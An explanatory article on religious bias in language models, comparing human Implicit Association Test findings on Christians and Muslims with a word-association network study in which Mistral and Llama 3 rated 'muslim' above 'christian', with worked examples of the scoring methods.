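# Religious bias in language models: how models and people rate Christians and Muslims

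## What does it mean for a language model to prefer one religion to another?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to produce text from very large collections of human writing. Religious bias in a language model is a consistent difference in how the model describes, rates or responds to people of different faiths. In a 2026 survey cited in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026), Reade and colleagues concluded that researchers have studied religion less than other categories of bias. Much of the existing work concerns Muslims, because early models associated them with violence.

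A more recent result points the other way. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, compared people and three models on the same scale. For the people, mostly native English speakers from countries such as the US and the UK, "christian" had more positive associations than "muslim". For two of the models, Mistral (from the French company of that name) and Meta's Llama 3, the order was reversed. "Christian" was still on the positive side of the scale for all three models, so the two were not hostile to Christians. The reversal is surprising because models learn from human text and would be expected to copy the human ordering.

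The two models responded to cue words with other words, and Abramski and colleagues calculated how close each religious label was to pleasant and unpleasant words. The models did not state that they liked Muslims more, and nobody asked them to choose between a Christian and a Muslim job applicant.

### Valence, stereotype and unequal treatment

Preference here is measured by valence, which is how positive or negative a word or idea is, apart from any specific trait. People rate thousands of words from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). A religious label has a positive valence, relative to other labels, when the words most strongly associated with it tend to have high ratings.

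A stereotype is more specific, because it ties a group to a particular trait. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) recounts the best-known case. In 2021, Abid and colleagues gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, a prompt about Muslims, and 66% of its completions referred to terrorism, assault or other violence. For Christians, Jews, Buddhists and other groups, the figure was between 5% and 15%.

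A group can have a flattering stereotype and still have an unremarkable valence. Stereotype and valence are easy to confuse because some stereotypes, such as that of violence, lower valence. In *Divine LLaMAs*, Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024) told seven models to answer as a person of a given faith, for instance a devout Muslim or a cultural Catholic. The models then had to name the main emotion that person would feel at some event, such as a grandmother's death. Every model strongly tended to attribute compassion to Buddhists. Yet in the word association study, all three models gave "buddhist" a lower valence than people did.

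Unequal treatment concerns the advice a model gives a user, the decision it recommends, and whether it answers at all. Israelsen and colleagues tested for it by having a simulated user tell 20 models that they had belonged to one religion all their life and felt drawn to another, and then swapping the two religions. They consider a model consistent if it encourages every conversion or urges caution about every conversion. They looked for asymmetry, where a model supports leaving religion A but not religion B. They do not automatically call this bias, because some religions do not accept new members, and a model that discourages someone from joining one of them may be right about the facts.

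The same family of models can give quite different results on each of these measures. In the word association study, both Llama 3 and Mistral had "muslim" above "christian" on valence. When Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues tested the smaller of two Llama 3 models, the emotion it most often attributed to Muslims was *khushu*, a state of humility before God, which is a stereotype of piety but hardly an insult. That model also refused to answer 7.39% of the Muslim prompts, its second-highest refusal rate after the one for Jews (7.70%), while the larger Llama 3 model almost never refused. Mistral attributed somewhat more compassion and gratitude to Christians than to other Abrahamic groups. The comparison is rough because the two studies may have used different versions of these models, but it is still a reason to be wary of predicting a model's advice from its word associations.

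### Implicit preference and explicit attitude

An explicit preference is one that a person or model states when asked, while an implicit preference is one that a researcher infers from the speed or pattern of associations. Researchers usually measure implicit preferences in people with the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a timed sorting task.

Many writers use "implicit" to mean unconscious. Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021), in *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, recommend using it to mean only that the measurement was indirect, because no indirect test isolates unconscious processes. Other psychologists, including De Houwer, prefer to treat "implicit" as a synonym for "automatic". The definition based on indirect measurement is much easier to apply to language models, because it doesn't require deciding whether they have an unconscious.

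How closely implicit and explicit measures agree depends on the topic. Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003), in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, compared IAT scores with stated preferences among visitors to a public website. The correlation was .69 for the presidential candidates Bush and Gore, but only .11 for young versus old people. In a later chapter in the same series, Lane, Banaji and colleagues (2007) argue that an IAT score is no more a person's "true" attitude than an answer on a questionnaire. Implicit and explicit bias can differ in language models too. Abramski and colleagues point out that implicit biases can affect a model's answers and decisions even when it has little or no explicit bias.

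### How the Implicit Association Test works

The test relies on people sorting things faster when two categories they associate with each other share a response key. A participant sees one word or picture at a time and presses a left or right key to classify it. *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes in Children and Adults* (Heiphetz, Spelke and Banaji, 2012) describes a version on Christianity and Judaism, with items such as "church" and "priest", "synagogue" and "rabbi", "marvelous" and "superb", "tragic" and "horrible". A version for Christians and Muslims could replace the Jewish items with "mosque" and "imam". With the standard sequence from Greenwald and colleagues' 2003 paper, it would run as follows.

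| Block | Trials | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Christian | Muslim |
| 2 | 20 | Good | Bad |
| 3 | 20 | Christian or good | Muslim or bad |
| 4 | 40 | Christian or good | Muslim or bad |
| 5 | 20 | Muslim | Christian |
| 6 | 20 | Muslim or good | Christian or bad |
| 7 | 40 | Muslim or good | Christian or bad |

Participants learn the keys in Blocks 1 and 2. In Blocks 3 and 4, religious items alternate with good and bad words, and Christian items share a key with good words. In Block 5, the two religions switch sides so participants can unlearn the old arrangement. In Blocks 6 and 7, Muslim items share a key with good words. Half of the participants get the pairings in the opposite order, because the pairing that comes first tends to have an advantage.

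The result is the D score. In its simple form:

D = (mean time with Muslim + good − mean time with Christian + good) ÷ standard deviation of all the response times in both pairings

Suppose a participant takes 850 milliseconds on average to respond when Muslim items share a key with good words, and 750 milliseconds when Christian items do. If the standard deviation of all the times is 250 milliseconds, then D = (850 − 750) ÷ 250 = 0.4. The positive sign means the participant was faster when Christian items shared a key with good words.

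Slow people tend to have larger gaps between the pairings merely because all their times are longer, and dividing by the standard deviation reduces this effect. If a participant who averages 850 and 750 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 250, took twice as long over everything, the averages would be 1,700 and 1,500 milliseconds and the standard deviation would be 500. The raw gap would double from 100 to 200 milliseconds, but D would still be 0.4. In their data on committed Bush and Gore supporters, Greenwald and colleagues found that the slowest group's average raw gap was about six times the fastest group's. With D, the ratio was about 1.4.

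The full scoring procedure compares Block 3 with Block 6 and Block 4 with Block 7, divides each difference by its own standard deviation, and averages the two results. It excludes trials longer than ten seconds, as well as participants who answered more than a tenth of the trials in under 300 milliseconds, since they were probably just hitting keys. It also adds a time penalty for errors.

A single person's score on the test is noisy. Greenwald and colleagues put the average correlation between a first and a second sitting at .50, which is high enough for comparing groups but too low for diagnosing an individual from one test. Researchers have also disputed whether a score of zero means no preference. Blanton and colleagues argued that on the race version of the test the neutral point is about half a standard deviation above zero, so the test overcounts people with a pro-White preference.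 Cvencek and colleagues later analyzed 36 studies and found support for zero as the neutral point. Cvencek also co-wrote the 2021 guidance, which endorses that analysis.

### A relative score

The score is always a comparison. A D of 0.4 is equally consistent with a person who likes Christians and has no feelings about Muslims, one who is neutral about Christians and dislikes Muslims, and one who likes both but likes Christians a little more. Heiphetz and colleagues call a positive score "pro-Christian" for brevity, but add that it could also indicate an anti-Jewish bias. Looking only at the trials with Muslim items does not solve the problem. Lane and colleagues report that Nosek and colleagues examined that approach in 2005 and judged it inappropriate.

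Valence scores for models have the same limitation. The word association study measures how positive each label is relative to the other religious labels, so a higher score for "muslim" than for "christian" does not by itself show whether a model is unusually warm towards Muslims or unusually cool towards Christians.

The IAT can also measure stereotypes if the researcher replaces "good" and "bad" with traits. But "strong" is a more pleasant word than "weak", so a test of whether people associate men with strength can end up measuring whether they like men. Rudman and colleagues dealt with this by putting both pleasant and unpleasant words in each list, with "mighty" and "violent" for strong and "gentle" and "feeble" for weak. A test of whether people associate Muslims with "violent" or "peaceful" would have the same flaw, but worse, because almost everyone finds "violent" unpleasant.

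### Where a model's associations come from

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next word in an enormous quantity of text, and after each prediction the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual word more probable in that context. After enough adjustments, those numbers reflect which words tend to appear together in human writing. If the text often mentions Muslims in connection with attacks, words about attacks become more probable after "Muslim", regardless of what the writers meant. In post-training, developers train the model further on examples of good answers to instructions and on people's ratings of its answers, which makes some kinds of reply more likely and others rare.

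Post-training can therefore change what a model says about a religion without removing everything it learned before. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026), a study of AI financial advice, traces religious bias to asymmetries in both the data and the fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Abramski and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that fine-tuning against a bias may have given some models the opposite bias.

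A model prefers Muslims to Christians if some measured quantity is higher for one label than for the other, and is higher again when someone repeats the test. This doesn't require the model to have feelings about religion. The test needs repeating because a model can give different replies to the same prompt. The word association data for both people and models come from 100 rounds of replies to each cue word. Abramski and colleagues describe human biases as often having an emotional side, and those of models as "largely structural and probabilistic". Even for people, a score may not show prejudice. The website that hosted the IAT told visitors that many people with an automatic preference for one race are not prejudiced in the ordinary sense, because they do not endorse the preference.

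### The choice of label

"Muslim" refers to a person, "Islam" to a religion and "Arab" to an ethnicity. Most Muslims are not Arabs, and millions of Arabs are Christians. A name such as Mohammed suggests a religion without stating it. A model may respond differently to each kind of term, so Abramski and colleagues insist on labels of the same kind, such as "buddhist" rather than "buddhism" in a list with "christian" and "muslim". A smaller weakness of their method is that it gives each spelling a single place in the network, so it cannot separate "christian" as a religious label from "christian" as a first name.

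The framing of a test can change which group people appear to prefer. Lane and colleagues describe an Implicit Association Test (IAT) in which Mitchell and colleagues used well-liked Black athletes and disliked White politicians as the items. Participants preferred the athletes when they sorted by occupation and the politicians when they sorted by race. The public IAT website offered a test that compared "Arab Muslims" with "Other Peoples", so its scores mix attitudes to a religion with attitudes to an ethnicity.

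More specific labels change the results for models as well. In the emotion study, Llama 3 models answered with *khushu* more often for more devout Muslims, while the older Llama 2 models gave "cultural" Muslims mainly shame. Israelsen and colleagues avoided the broad labels and asked about Sunni and Shiite Muslims, Catholics, Evangelical Protestants and Mainline Protestants. Names may be the most awkward case for developers. Job and loan applications usually include a name but seldom mention a religion, and 2022 work by Hemmatian and Varshney, cited by Israelsen and colleagues, found that bias reappeared with common Muslim names even after fine-tuning had corrected the openly biased responses.

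## What implicit preferences do people show between Christians and Muslims?

On average, Americans who take an Implicit Association Test (IAT) on religion find it easier to pair good words with Christianity than with Islam. American Muslims tend to show the opposite preference, so a good part of the average preference comes from people favouring their own religion. Two of the language models reversed the average American ordering.

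The most direct study of implicit preferences between Christians and Muslims is two decades old. *Patterns and Personality Correlates of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Toward Christians and Muslims* (Rowatt, Franklin and Cotton, 2005) tested a predominantly Christian sample in the United States and found a moderate implicit preference for Christians. Participants also rated Christians higher when asked directly, but their stated attitudes correlated only slightly with their IAT results.

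Rowatt and colleagues also asked participants about anti-Arab racism, religious fundamentalism, right-wing authoritarianism and social dominance orientation (a liking for hierarchy between groups). People who scored higher on these scales stated more negative attitudes towards Muslims, but their implicit preferences were no more pro-Christian than other participants'. This may be because people absorb the implicit preference from their surroundings or from belonging to a group, whatever their ideology. But the test is also noisy, which makes correlations look weaker than they are. If two sittings of the test correlate at .50, a true correlation of .30 with a personality trait would show up as only about .21, which a small study could easily miss.

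### A study of Christians, Jews and Hindus

Abramski and colleagues, who found the reversal in language models, cite the 2012 study by Heiphetz and colleagues as evidence of the human pattern. But that study tested attitudes to Christians and Jews, not Muslims. Its 33 adult participants, all American Christians, read illustrated stories about a Christian child and a Jewish child, answered questions about the two children, and then took an IAT on Christianity and Judaism.

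The adults' average D score was 0.43 in favour of Christianity. With 32 usable scores and a standard deviation of 0.45, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.27 to 0.59, so the preference is very unlikely to be due to chance, though its size is uncertain. Heiphetz and colleagues call it strong, but it would count as moderate under the cut-offs used by Project Implicit, the organization behind the public IAT website. *How is physicians' implicit prejudice against the obese and mentally ill moderated by specialty and experience?* lists those cut-offs as 0.15 for a slight preference, 0.35 for a moderate one and 0.65 for a strong one.

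When asked directly, the same adults showed no clear preference. They picked the Christian child 50% of the time on questions about whom they liked. They attributed 61% of the bad deeds and 41% of the good deeds to the Christian child, but neither figure differed significantly from chance.

Heiphetz and colleagues ran four experiments with children aged six to eight whose parents described them as Christian. The stories stressed the differences between the characters' religions in two of the experiments and made the religions seem similar in the other two.

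| Participants | Compared with Christians | Religions presented as | Average D | Stated preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 adults | Jews | Similar | 0.43 | None |
| 24 children | Hindus | Very different | 0.21 | For the Christian child |
| 35 children | Jews | Very different | 0.15 | For the Christian child on most questions |
| 17 children | Jews | Similar | 0.29 | None |
| 24 children | Jews | Similar | 0.24 | None |

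The children's stated preference disappeared when the religions seemed similar, but their implicit preference remained. Children this young do not usually censor what they say about groups unless prompted, so this gap is harder to attribute to people hiding their prejudices, which is how psychologists often explain such gaps.

These experiments left out Muslims, and their participants belonged to the country's dominant religion, so they could have been favouring either their own group or the dominant one. The children also tended to think of the Christian child, rather than the Hindu child, as the American one, by 20 votes to 4. Researchers need participants from several religions to separate these influences.

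### Own religion first, then a shared order

*The Rules of Implicit Evaluation by Race, Religion, and Age* (Axt, Ebersole and Nosek, 2014) reports three studies, one each on race, religion and age, with more than 200,000 participants in total. The participants were Americans who took a shortened version of the Implicit Association Test (IAT) online. In the religion study, people had the most positive associations with their own religion, followed by Christianity, Judaism, Hinduism or Buddhism, and then Islam. Hinduism and Buddhism share a place because each participant's test included only one of them.

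The rule gives a different ranking for each group:

| Participant's religion | Implicit ranking, most positive first |
|---|---|
| Christian | Christianity, Judaism, Hinduism or Buddhism, Islam |
| Jewish | Judaism, Christianity, Hinduism or Buddhism, Islam |
| Hindu | Hinduism, Christianity, Judaism, Islam |
| Buddhist | Buddhism, Christianity, Judaism, Islam |
| Muslim | Islam, Christianity, Judaism, Hinduism or Buddhism |
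| None of these | Christianity, Judaism, Hinduism or Buddhism, Islam |

According to *The Hidden Rules of Bigotry*, a column from the Association for Psychological Science, every group followed this order precisely, and so did people who belonged to none of these religions. The association's press release, *Research Reveals Pervasive Implicit Hierarchies for Race, Religion, and Age*, has the more cautious wording that this was the usual order. At least one result was odd: non-religious participants were unusually positive about Buddhism, and nobody knows why.

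Muslim participants typically rank Islam above Christianity, the same order that Mistral and Llama 3 produced. Christian participants rank Christianity above Islam, but a preference for their own religion would be enough to explain that. Jews, Hindus, Buddhists and people with no religion provide better evidence of a shared cultural ranking, because they belong to neither religion and still tend to rank Christianity higher.

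The ranking also doesn't show how far apart the religions are. In a sample this large, even a tiny difference would be statistically significant, so Americans could place Islam far below Hinduism or only just below it. And people who choose to take a psychology test on a website are not a random sample of Americans.

### Religions, people and names

These tests use different items, and they may not all measure the same attitude. Draine's script for the software company Millisecond, which reproduces the religion test of Axt, Ebersole and Nosek, has participants sort words such as "Church" and "Koran". The word association study used labels for people instead. Someone could dislike the Koran and have nothing against Muslims, or the reverse.

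Some evidence suggests that the difference is small, though only for Christians and Jews. The 17 children in the table above sorted the faces of Christian and Jewish characters, and their average D was 0.29. To check this point, Heiphetz and colleagues had 24 children sort religious symbols instead in the last experiment, and D was 0.24. With samples that small, the two figures are indistinguishable. Islam could be different, because public arguments about it often separate the religion from its followers.

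Tests that use names can also mix religion with ethnicity. Earlier Dutch researchers had given teachers an IAT in which they classified names as "Dutch" or "Turkish/Moroccan". *How Do I Get on With my Teacher?*, a study of Islamic primary schools in the Netherlands, used the same names but had teachers classify them as "Muslim" or "non-Muslim". Reusing the names made sense because almost all Muslims in the Netherlands have an ethnic minority background, but the scores therefore reflect attitudes to both religion and ethnicity, like those from the public website's "Arab Muslims" test.

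### How Muslims rate Muslims

Muslims in Western countries are a minority that many of their neighbours view negatively, and psychologists disagree about how this affects Muslims' attitudes towards their own group. Social identity theory predicts that people favour their own group, partly because doing so supports their self-esteem. System justification theory, which Jost and Banaji introduced in 1994, predicts that members of disadvantaged groups absorb society's negative views of them and may come to prefer the dominant group without saying so. The theory therefore predicts that this preference will appear more on tests such as the IAT than in questionnaires.

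Axt, Moran and Bar-Anan (2018), in *Simultaneous ingroup and outgroup favoritism in implicit social cognition*, argue that people can implicitly favour their own group and another group at the same time. They gave members of racial, religious and sexual minorities some tests that focused on good words and others that focused on bad words. Participants favoured their own group on the tests about good words. On the tests about bad words, this preference shrank, and some groups favoured the dominant group instead. Axt and colleagues suggest that people link their own group with good things because they think well of themselves, but learn from the surrounding culture to link it with bad things.

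The basic contrast held up in a 2025 replication by Colvin and colleagues, which FORRT, a project that catalogues replications, lists as successful. The average D was 0.25 in size on the test that emphasized good words and 0.01 on the test that emphasized bad words, a difference of about half a standard deviation. These numbers are for the method in general and do not measure the effect among Muslims. Still, they suggest that a Muslim's apparent preference could depend on which words the test emphasizes. A single valence score combines good and bad words, so it would be worth checking whether the same is true of language models.

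*Group Evaluations Among Members of Disadvantaged Groups* (Essien, 2020) found little sign that Muslims prefer the majority group. Muslim participants took the Affect Misattribution Procedure, in which people see a picture and then immediately judge whether an unfamiliar symbol is pleasant. The picture influences their judgement. On two versions of this test, participants preferred Arabs and Muslims to White people, and they reported the same preference on questionnaires. Essien also used a technique that reconstructs the face a person imagines for a typical Muslim. Other people rated the faces Muslims imagined as more trustworthy than those from a comparison sample. In a separate study, Turkish-German participants preferred Turkish to German on two variants of the IAT, but reported equal warmth towards both groups.

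These comparisons show that a minority can keep an implicit preference for itself even where the majority looks down on it, though none of them compares Muslims with Christians. But when Essien combined large online samples covering eight social identities in 14 countries, disadvantaged groups on average preferred the advantaged group on the IAT. The results varied widely, with some groups always favouring themselves and others always favouring the advantaged group, so an average across minorities is a poor guide to which group Muslims will prefer.

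### Côte d'Ivoire and Indonesia

Most of this research comes from countries where Christians are the majority. For *Measuring and Reducing Religious Bias in Post-Conflict Zones*, McCauley (2014) tested 651 residents of Bouaké, a city in Côte d'Ivoire, in the spring of 2009. Of these, 369 were Muslims and 223 were Christians. Rebels had captured the city in 2002, at the start of a civil war that began over political exclusion but that many Ivorians came to see as a conflict between a Muslim north and a Christian south.

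Few people in Bouaké were used to taking tests on a keyboard, so McCauley used a paper version. Participants had one minute per page to sort as many words as they could, out of 40. Some were good or bad words such as "happy" and "hatred", and the rest were recognizably Muslim or Christian names such as Mohamed and Christine. Each page used one of the two pairings. If X is the higher number of correct answers on a page and Y the lower, the score is:

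(X ÷ Y) × √(X − Y)

Someone who sorted 26 words on one page and 24 on the other would score (26 ÷ 24) × √2, or about 1.5. A positive score means a preference for Christians, and a negative score means a preference for Muslims. These scores are on a different scale from D, so they can't be compared directly with the American adults' 0.43.

Christians who had seen no peace message averaged 2.51, and Muslims averaged −1.43. Both groups favoured themselves, but the Christians did so more strongly, and the difference was statistically significant. The direction of these preferences is much better established than their strength. McCauley divided the 651 participants into five groups, so if the groups were about equal in size, these averages come from only about 45 Christians and 74 Muslims. McCauley describes the overall level of bias, 1.86, as strong because it is far above 0.70, but that cut-off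 is for an average divided by its standard deviation, and 1.86 appears to be a raw average from the paper test.

McCauley attributes the asymmetry to status. Christians had long held political power in Côte d'Ivoire, and members of higher-status groups tend to favour their own group more. This fits the American ranking, in which the culturally dominant religion gets an advantage on top of everyone's preference for their own. But Christians in Bouaké may also have had more recent reasons for disliking Muslims, since many Christians had fled while the rebels held the city and those who remained had become a minority there. A name can also suggest ethnicity, which overlapped with religion. The main northern ethnic groups accounted for 74% of the Muslims and 29% of the Christians.

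The scores also varied with what people watched before the test. The other four groups saw a five-minute video in which a Christian and a Muslim leader called for peace. When political leaders talked about beliefs the two religions share, the average preference for one's own group fell to 1.73 among Christians and 0.96 among Muslims. When the same leaders talked about economic interests, Muslims' preference rose to 2.24. When religious leaders talked about the economy, Christians' preference rose to 3.14. With eight comparisons, one or two of these changes could be chance. But if even some are real, a short film can shift an implicit preference by a third or more, which is hard to reconcile with a deep and stable attitude.

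Hafiyah, Puri and Shadewi (2011) studied implicit attitudes in Indonesia, where Muslims are the majority. In *Menguji Sikap Implisit dengan Implicit Association Test* ("Examining Implicit Attitudes with the Implicit Association Test"), they developed a Muslim–Christian IAT and analyzed the results of 110 first-year students at the University of Indonesia. They predicted that students of each religion would favour their own. The two groups' scores differed significantly. The IAT also showed a bigger gap between the religions than students admitted to on questionnaires, including among some who denied any negative attitude to the other group.

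If the American ranking comes from the religions themselves, it should appear in Indonesia too. If it comes from the surrounding culture, Indonesians who belong to neither religion should tend to favour Islam. Testing this group would be better than comparing Muslims with Christians, whose preference for their own group would skew the results.

### What people say when asked

Explicit attitudes do not closely follow the implicit ranking. Axt writes in *My Research*, a summary of this work, that the consistent hierarchies in the 2014 study did not appear in people's explicit ratings. People in Rowatt and colleagues' sample openly favoured Christians over Muslims. The adults in Heiphetz and colleagues' study expressed no preference between Christians and Jews. The Turkish-Germans in Essien's study had an implicit preference for their own group but no explicit one.

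Politeness is an obvious explanation for the difference between explicit and implicit preferences. Many people believe they should treat religions equally, or at least think it rude to say otherwise. Axt suggests another explanation, that people base their explicit attitudes on their own beliefs about others, while their implicit attitudes also reflect beliefs that are widespread in their culture. If so, an American could sincerely reject the idea that Christianity is better than Islam and still associate Christianity with good words more quickly, after decades of hearing the two religions discussed differently.

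For the word association study of models, the relevant human evidence comes from implicit measures such as the IAT. If someone instead asked a chatbot which religion it preferred, the fair comparison would be with people's survey answers, which could easily show a different preference from their IAT scores.

### Does the test predict behaviour?

Psychologists have argued for years over how well IAT scores predict behaviour. Early studies compared the scores with small signs of discomfort, such as facial expressions and posture. Later ones looked at more deliberate behaviour, including votes, verdicts in hypothetical trials and the treatment of hypothetical patients.

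Supporters of the test published the first large synthesis. Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues (2009) combined 184 samples with 14,900 participants in the third paper of the series *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*. IAT scores had an average correlation of .274 with behaviour, judgements or physiological reactions. Explicit measures had a higher average correlation, .361, but their correlations varied much more and were weaker on sensitive topics, where people may want to make a good impression. Squaring these averages gives the share of variation each type of measure accounts for, about 8% for the IAT and 13% for explicit measures.

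In *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, Oswald and colleagues (2013), who are critics of the IAT, estimated a lower correlation of around .15, or about 2% of the variation. They concluded that the IAT predicted discrimination no better than simple questions did. Much of the gap between the two teams' estimates comes from their different rules about which results to include.

The defenders reply that even the lower estimate matters, because small biases can affect many people at once or the same person repeatedly. Suppose half of all employers treat Muslim applicants worse than Christian ones, and we divide employers into those with above-average and below-average IAT scores. A correlation of .15 would mean that 57.5% of the high scorers treat Muslims worse, compared with 42.5% of the low scorers. That difference would be serious for applicants across a whole country, but one employer's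 score would be almost no help in deciding whether that employer discriminates.

This reply seems right that a small correlation can be important, but it doesn't show that the IAT adds anything to asking people what they think, which is the point critics emphasize most. The blog Replication Index presents the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack's argument that much of the variation in IAT scores is measurement error. After a statistical correction for this error, scores on the race IAT correlate highly with what people say about themselves. On this view, the IAT is a poor measure of the same attitude that a questionnaire measures, and there is no separate hidden attitude. Essien also doubts that the test measures unconscious attitudes, because Hahn and colleagues found that people could predict their own IAT scores quite accurately.

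Random error pushes some scores up and others down, so it mostly cancels out in a group's average. It could explain why Rowatt and colleagues found only a slight correlation between implicit and explicit attitudes, but it could not by itself produce an average D of 0.43 among 32 Christian adults when they stated no preference.

Systematic error is more worrying because it doesn't cancel out. If Americans sort "church" faster than "mosque" because they see it more often, some of the apparent preference could be familiarity. Heiphetz and colleagues cite several studies in which familiarity alone could not explain IAT results, so it is unlikely to explain the whole preference, but those studies don't show how much it adds to a test on Islam. Familiarity could also affect language models, whose training data contains some religious words far more often than others.

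The debate over whether implicit measures predict behavior is mostly about race. Oswald and colleagues studied only race and ethnicity, so the correlations they found may not hold for how Christians treat Muslims.

### Whose preference is the human one?

The average preference in Bouaké depends heavily on the mix of participants. With equal numbers of Christians and Muslims, it would have been (2.51 − 1.43) ÷ 2, or 0.54, in favour of Christians. But about 62% of the Christians and Muslims McCauley recruited were Muslims, which brings the average down to 0.05. That seems to show a city with no religious preference, even though both groups clearly had one. If more than 64% had been Muslims, the average would have favoured Muslims.

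People do not share a single ordering of Christians and Muslims that a model could copy or reverse. The claim that "humans prefer Christians" describes mostly non-Muslim, largely American samples, and the people in the word association study also came mainly from English-speaking Western countries. Attitudes may also have changed since these studies were done. McCauley collected data in 2009, and the three other studies that directly compared attitudes to Christianity and Islam were published between 2005 and 2014.

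A model does not belong to a religion, so whatever makes Christians favour Christianity and Muslims favour Islam has no obvious counterpart in it. The closest human comparison is with people who belong to neither religion but have lived among the same books, news and conversations as everyone else. In the American data, those people tend to associate Christianity with good things more readily than they do Islam. A model that had simply absorbed the associations of that culture should do the same, so the reversal in Mistral and Llama 3 is more puzzling than a comparison with Christian participants alone would suggest.

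## How do models compare with people on the same scale?

A language model cannot take an Implicit Association Test (IAT) the way people do, because its response time doesn't show how closely it associates two ideas. Abramski and colleagues instead used free association, in which a participant sees a cue word and replies with the first words that come to mind. People and models can both do this, so their answers can be scored the same way. The results are fairly good evidence that Mistral and Llama 3 connect "muslim" with pleasant words more than people do. The evidence that these models rate "muslim" above "christian" is weaker, because it depends on a single word for each religion and on two scores whose relative sizes the method can distort.

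### The replies

The human replies come from the Small World of Words, an online project that collected them from 88,722 volunteers between 2011 and 2018. Half of the volunteers were native speakers of American English, and most of the rest spoke British, Canadian or Australian English. The data contain 100 sets of three replies for each of 12,282 cue words.

Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2025), in *The “LLM World of Words” English free association norms*, gave the same cue words to three language models: mistral-7b, llama3.1-8b and Anthropic's claude-3-5-haiku-latest (Haiku). They asked for the first three words the model associated with the cue, in as short an answer as possible, and gave "water, beach, sun" as a sample reply to "sea". They repeated the prompt 100 times for every cue word.

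Mistral and Llama 3 come in base versions, which have only been pretrained, and instruction-tuned versions. The names in the paper don't show which the researchers used. The tuned versions seem more likely, because the models followed the prompt well enough that only 3% to 6% of replies were missing.

Some replies were junk. Mistral often answered "input", "output" or "association", apparently because those words were in the prompt. One human volunteer used the reply box to explain that they had pressed enter by accident. The researchers corrected spelling, changed plurals to singulars and merged duplicates, which left 11,545 cue words, but they did not try to remove every nonsensical reply.

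### From replies to networks

The researchers then built one network for people and one for each model. Each word is a point, and the link between two words is weighted by how many times one came up in reply to the other. Links have no direction, so each link takes the larger of the two counts. If "cat" came up 20 times in reply to "dog", and "dog" came up 25 times in reply to "cat", the link has a weight of 25.

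The method ignores the direction of an association, which makes the association harder to hide. If a developer trained a model never to reply "terrorist" to "muslim", but the model still replied "muslim" to "terrorist", the network would link the two words.

To remove noise, the researchers dropped links with a weight of 1 and words that do not appear in WordNet, a large database of English words. They also dropped words not connected to the main body of the network.

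| Network | Different replies in the data | Words in final network | Links in final network | Average links per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 116,640 | 24,308 | 317,344 | 26 |
| Llama 3 | 105,367 | 38,987 | 546,866 | 28 |
| Mistral | 41,369 | 20,339 | 199,103 | 20 |
| Haiku | 15,275 | 15,596 | 64,599 | 8 |

These networks differ greatly in how varied the replies were. A rough measure is the number of links before filtering divided by the number of cue words. By this measure, people gave about 101 different replies to each cue word, Llama 3 about 67, Mistral about 36 and Haiku about 7. Each cue could get up to 300 replies, so Haiku was mostly repeating the same few words.

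Haiku's replies were mostly conventional. Among the words that appear in both its network and the human one, 76% of Haiku's links also appear in the human network, but 84% of the human links are missing from Haiku's. Llama 3's replies were much less conventional, and 81% of its links do not appear in the human network.

### Spreading activation

The next step is based on a theory of memory, which holds that hearing a word activates it in a person's memory and that the activation then spreads to related words. This would explain why people recognize "nurse" faster after seeing "doctor" than after an unrelated word. Abramski and colleagues simulated the process in each network by activating "christian", letting the activation spread and recording how much ended up on every word. They repeated this separately for "muslim", "buddhist", "jewish" and "atheist".

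At every step, a word keeps half of its activation and passes the other half to its neighbours, in proportion to the weights of the links. In an invented network, for example, "christian" is linked only to "church", with a weight of 30, and "jesus", with a weight of 20. "Church" is also linked to "wedding", with a weight of 10. If "christian" starts with 100 units, it keeps 50 in the first step and passes 30 to "church" and 20 to "jesus". In the second step, "church" keeps 15 units and passes 11.25 back to "christian" and 3.75 to "wedding". This makes "wedding" weakly associated with "christian", even though nobody gave one word in reply to the other.

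In the real simulations, the starting activation equals the number of words in the network. This choice doesn't affect the results, because the later scoring divides it out. The number of steps is twice the network's diameter, which is the number of links between the two words furthest apart.

The number of steps could affect the results. If the simulation ran forever, the activation would settle into the same pattern whichever religion it started from, with the best-connected words holding the most activation. The religions differ because the simulation stops before then, and the differences tend to shrink with more steps.

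### From activation to a valence score

Well-connected words receive a lot of activation from any starting point. To stop them from dominating, Abramski and colleagues normalized the activations twice. They first divided each religion's activations by the square root of the sum of their squares, so that all five religions had the same overall activation. Then they did the same for each word across the five religions.

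An invented example with two religions and three words shows how this works.

| Word | Valence | Activation from "christian" | Activation from "muslim" | Normalized, "christian" | Normalized, "muslim" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| peace | 0.9 | 3 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| church | 0.7 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| war | 0.1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

For "christian", the square root of 3² + 4² + 0² is 5, so the activations become 0.6, 0.8 and 0. The square root for "muslim" is also 5, so its activations become 0.8, 0 and 0.6. The next step normalizes the values by word. The values for "peace", 0.6 and 0.8, don't change because their squares already add up to 1. The values for "church" go from 0.8 and 0 to 1 and 0, and those for "war" go from 0 and 0.6 to 0 and 1.

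The last step is a regression, which fits a straight line through the words to predict their valence from their activation. The valence ratings come from a published list of about 20,000 English words. Words without a rating drop out, which must have removed nearly half of Llama 3's network, if not more. Abramski and colleagues ran a separate regression for each religion, and the slope of the line is that religion's valence score:

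slope = Σ(x − mean of x)(y − mean of y) ÷ Σ(x − mean of x)²

Here x is a word's normalized activation and y is its valence. For "christian", the slope is 0.333 ÷ 0.507, or about +0.66. For "muslim", it is −0.200 ÷ 0.560, or about −0.36. The positive slope means the more strongly "christian" activates a word, the more pleasant that word tends to be. "Muslim" activates "peace" more strongly than "christian" does, but its slope is negative because it is also the only label that activates "war".

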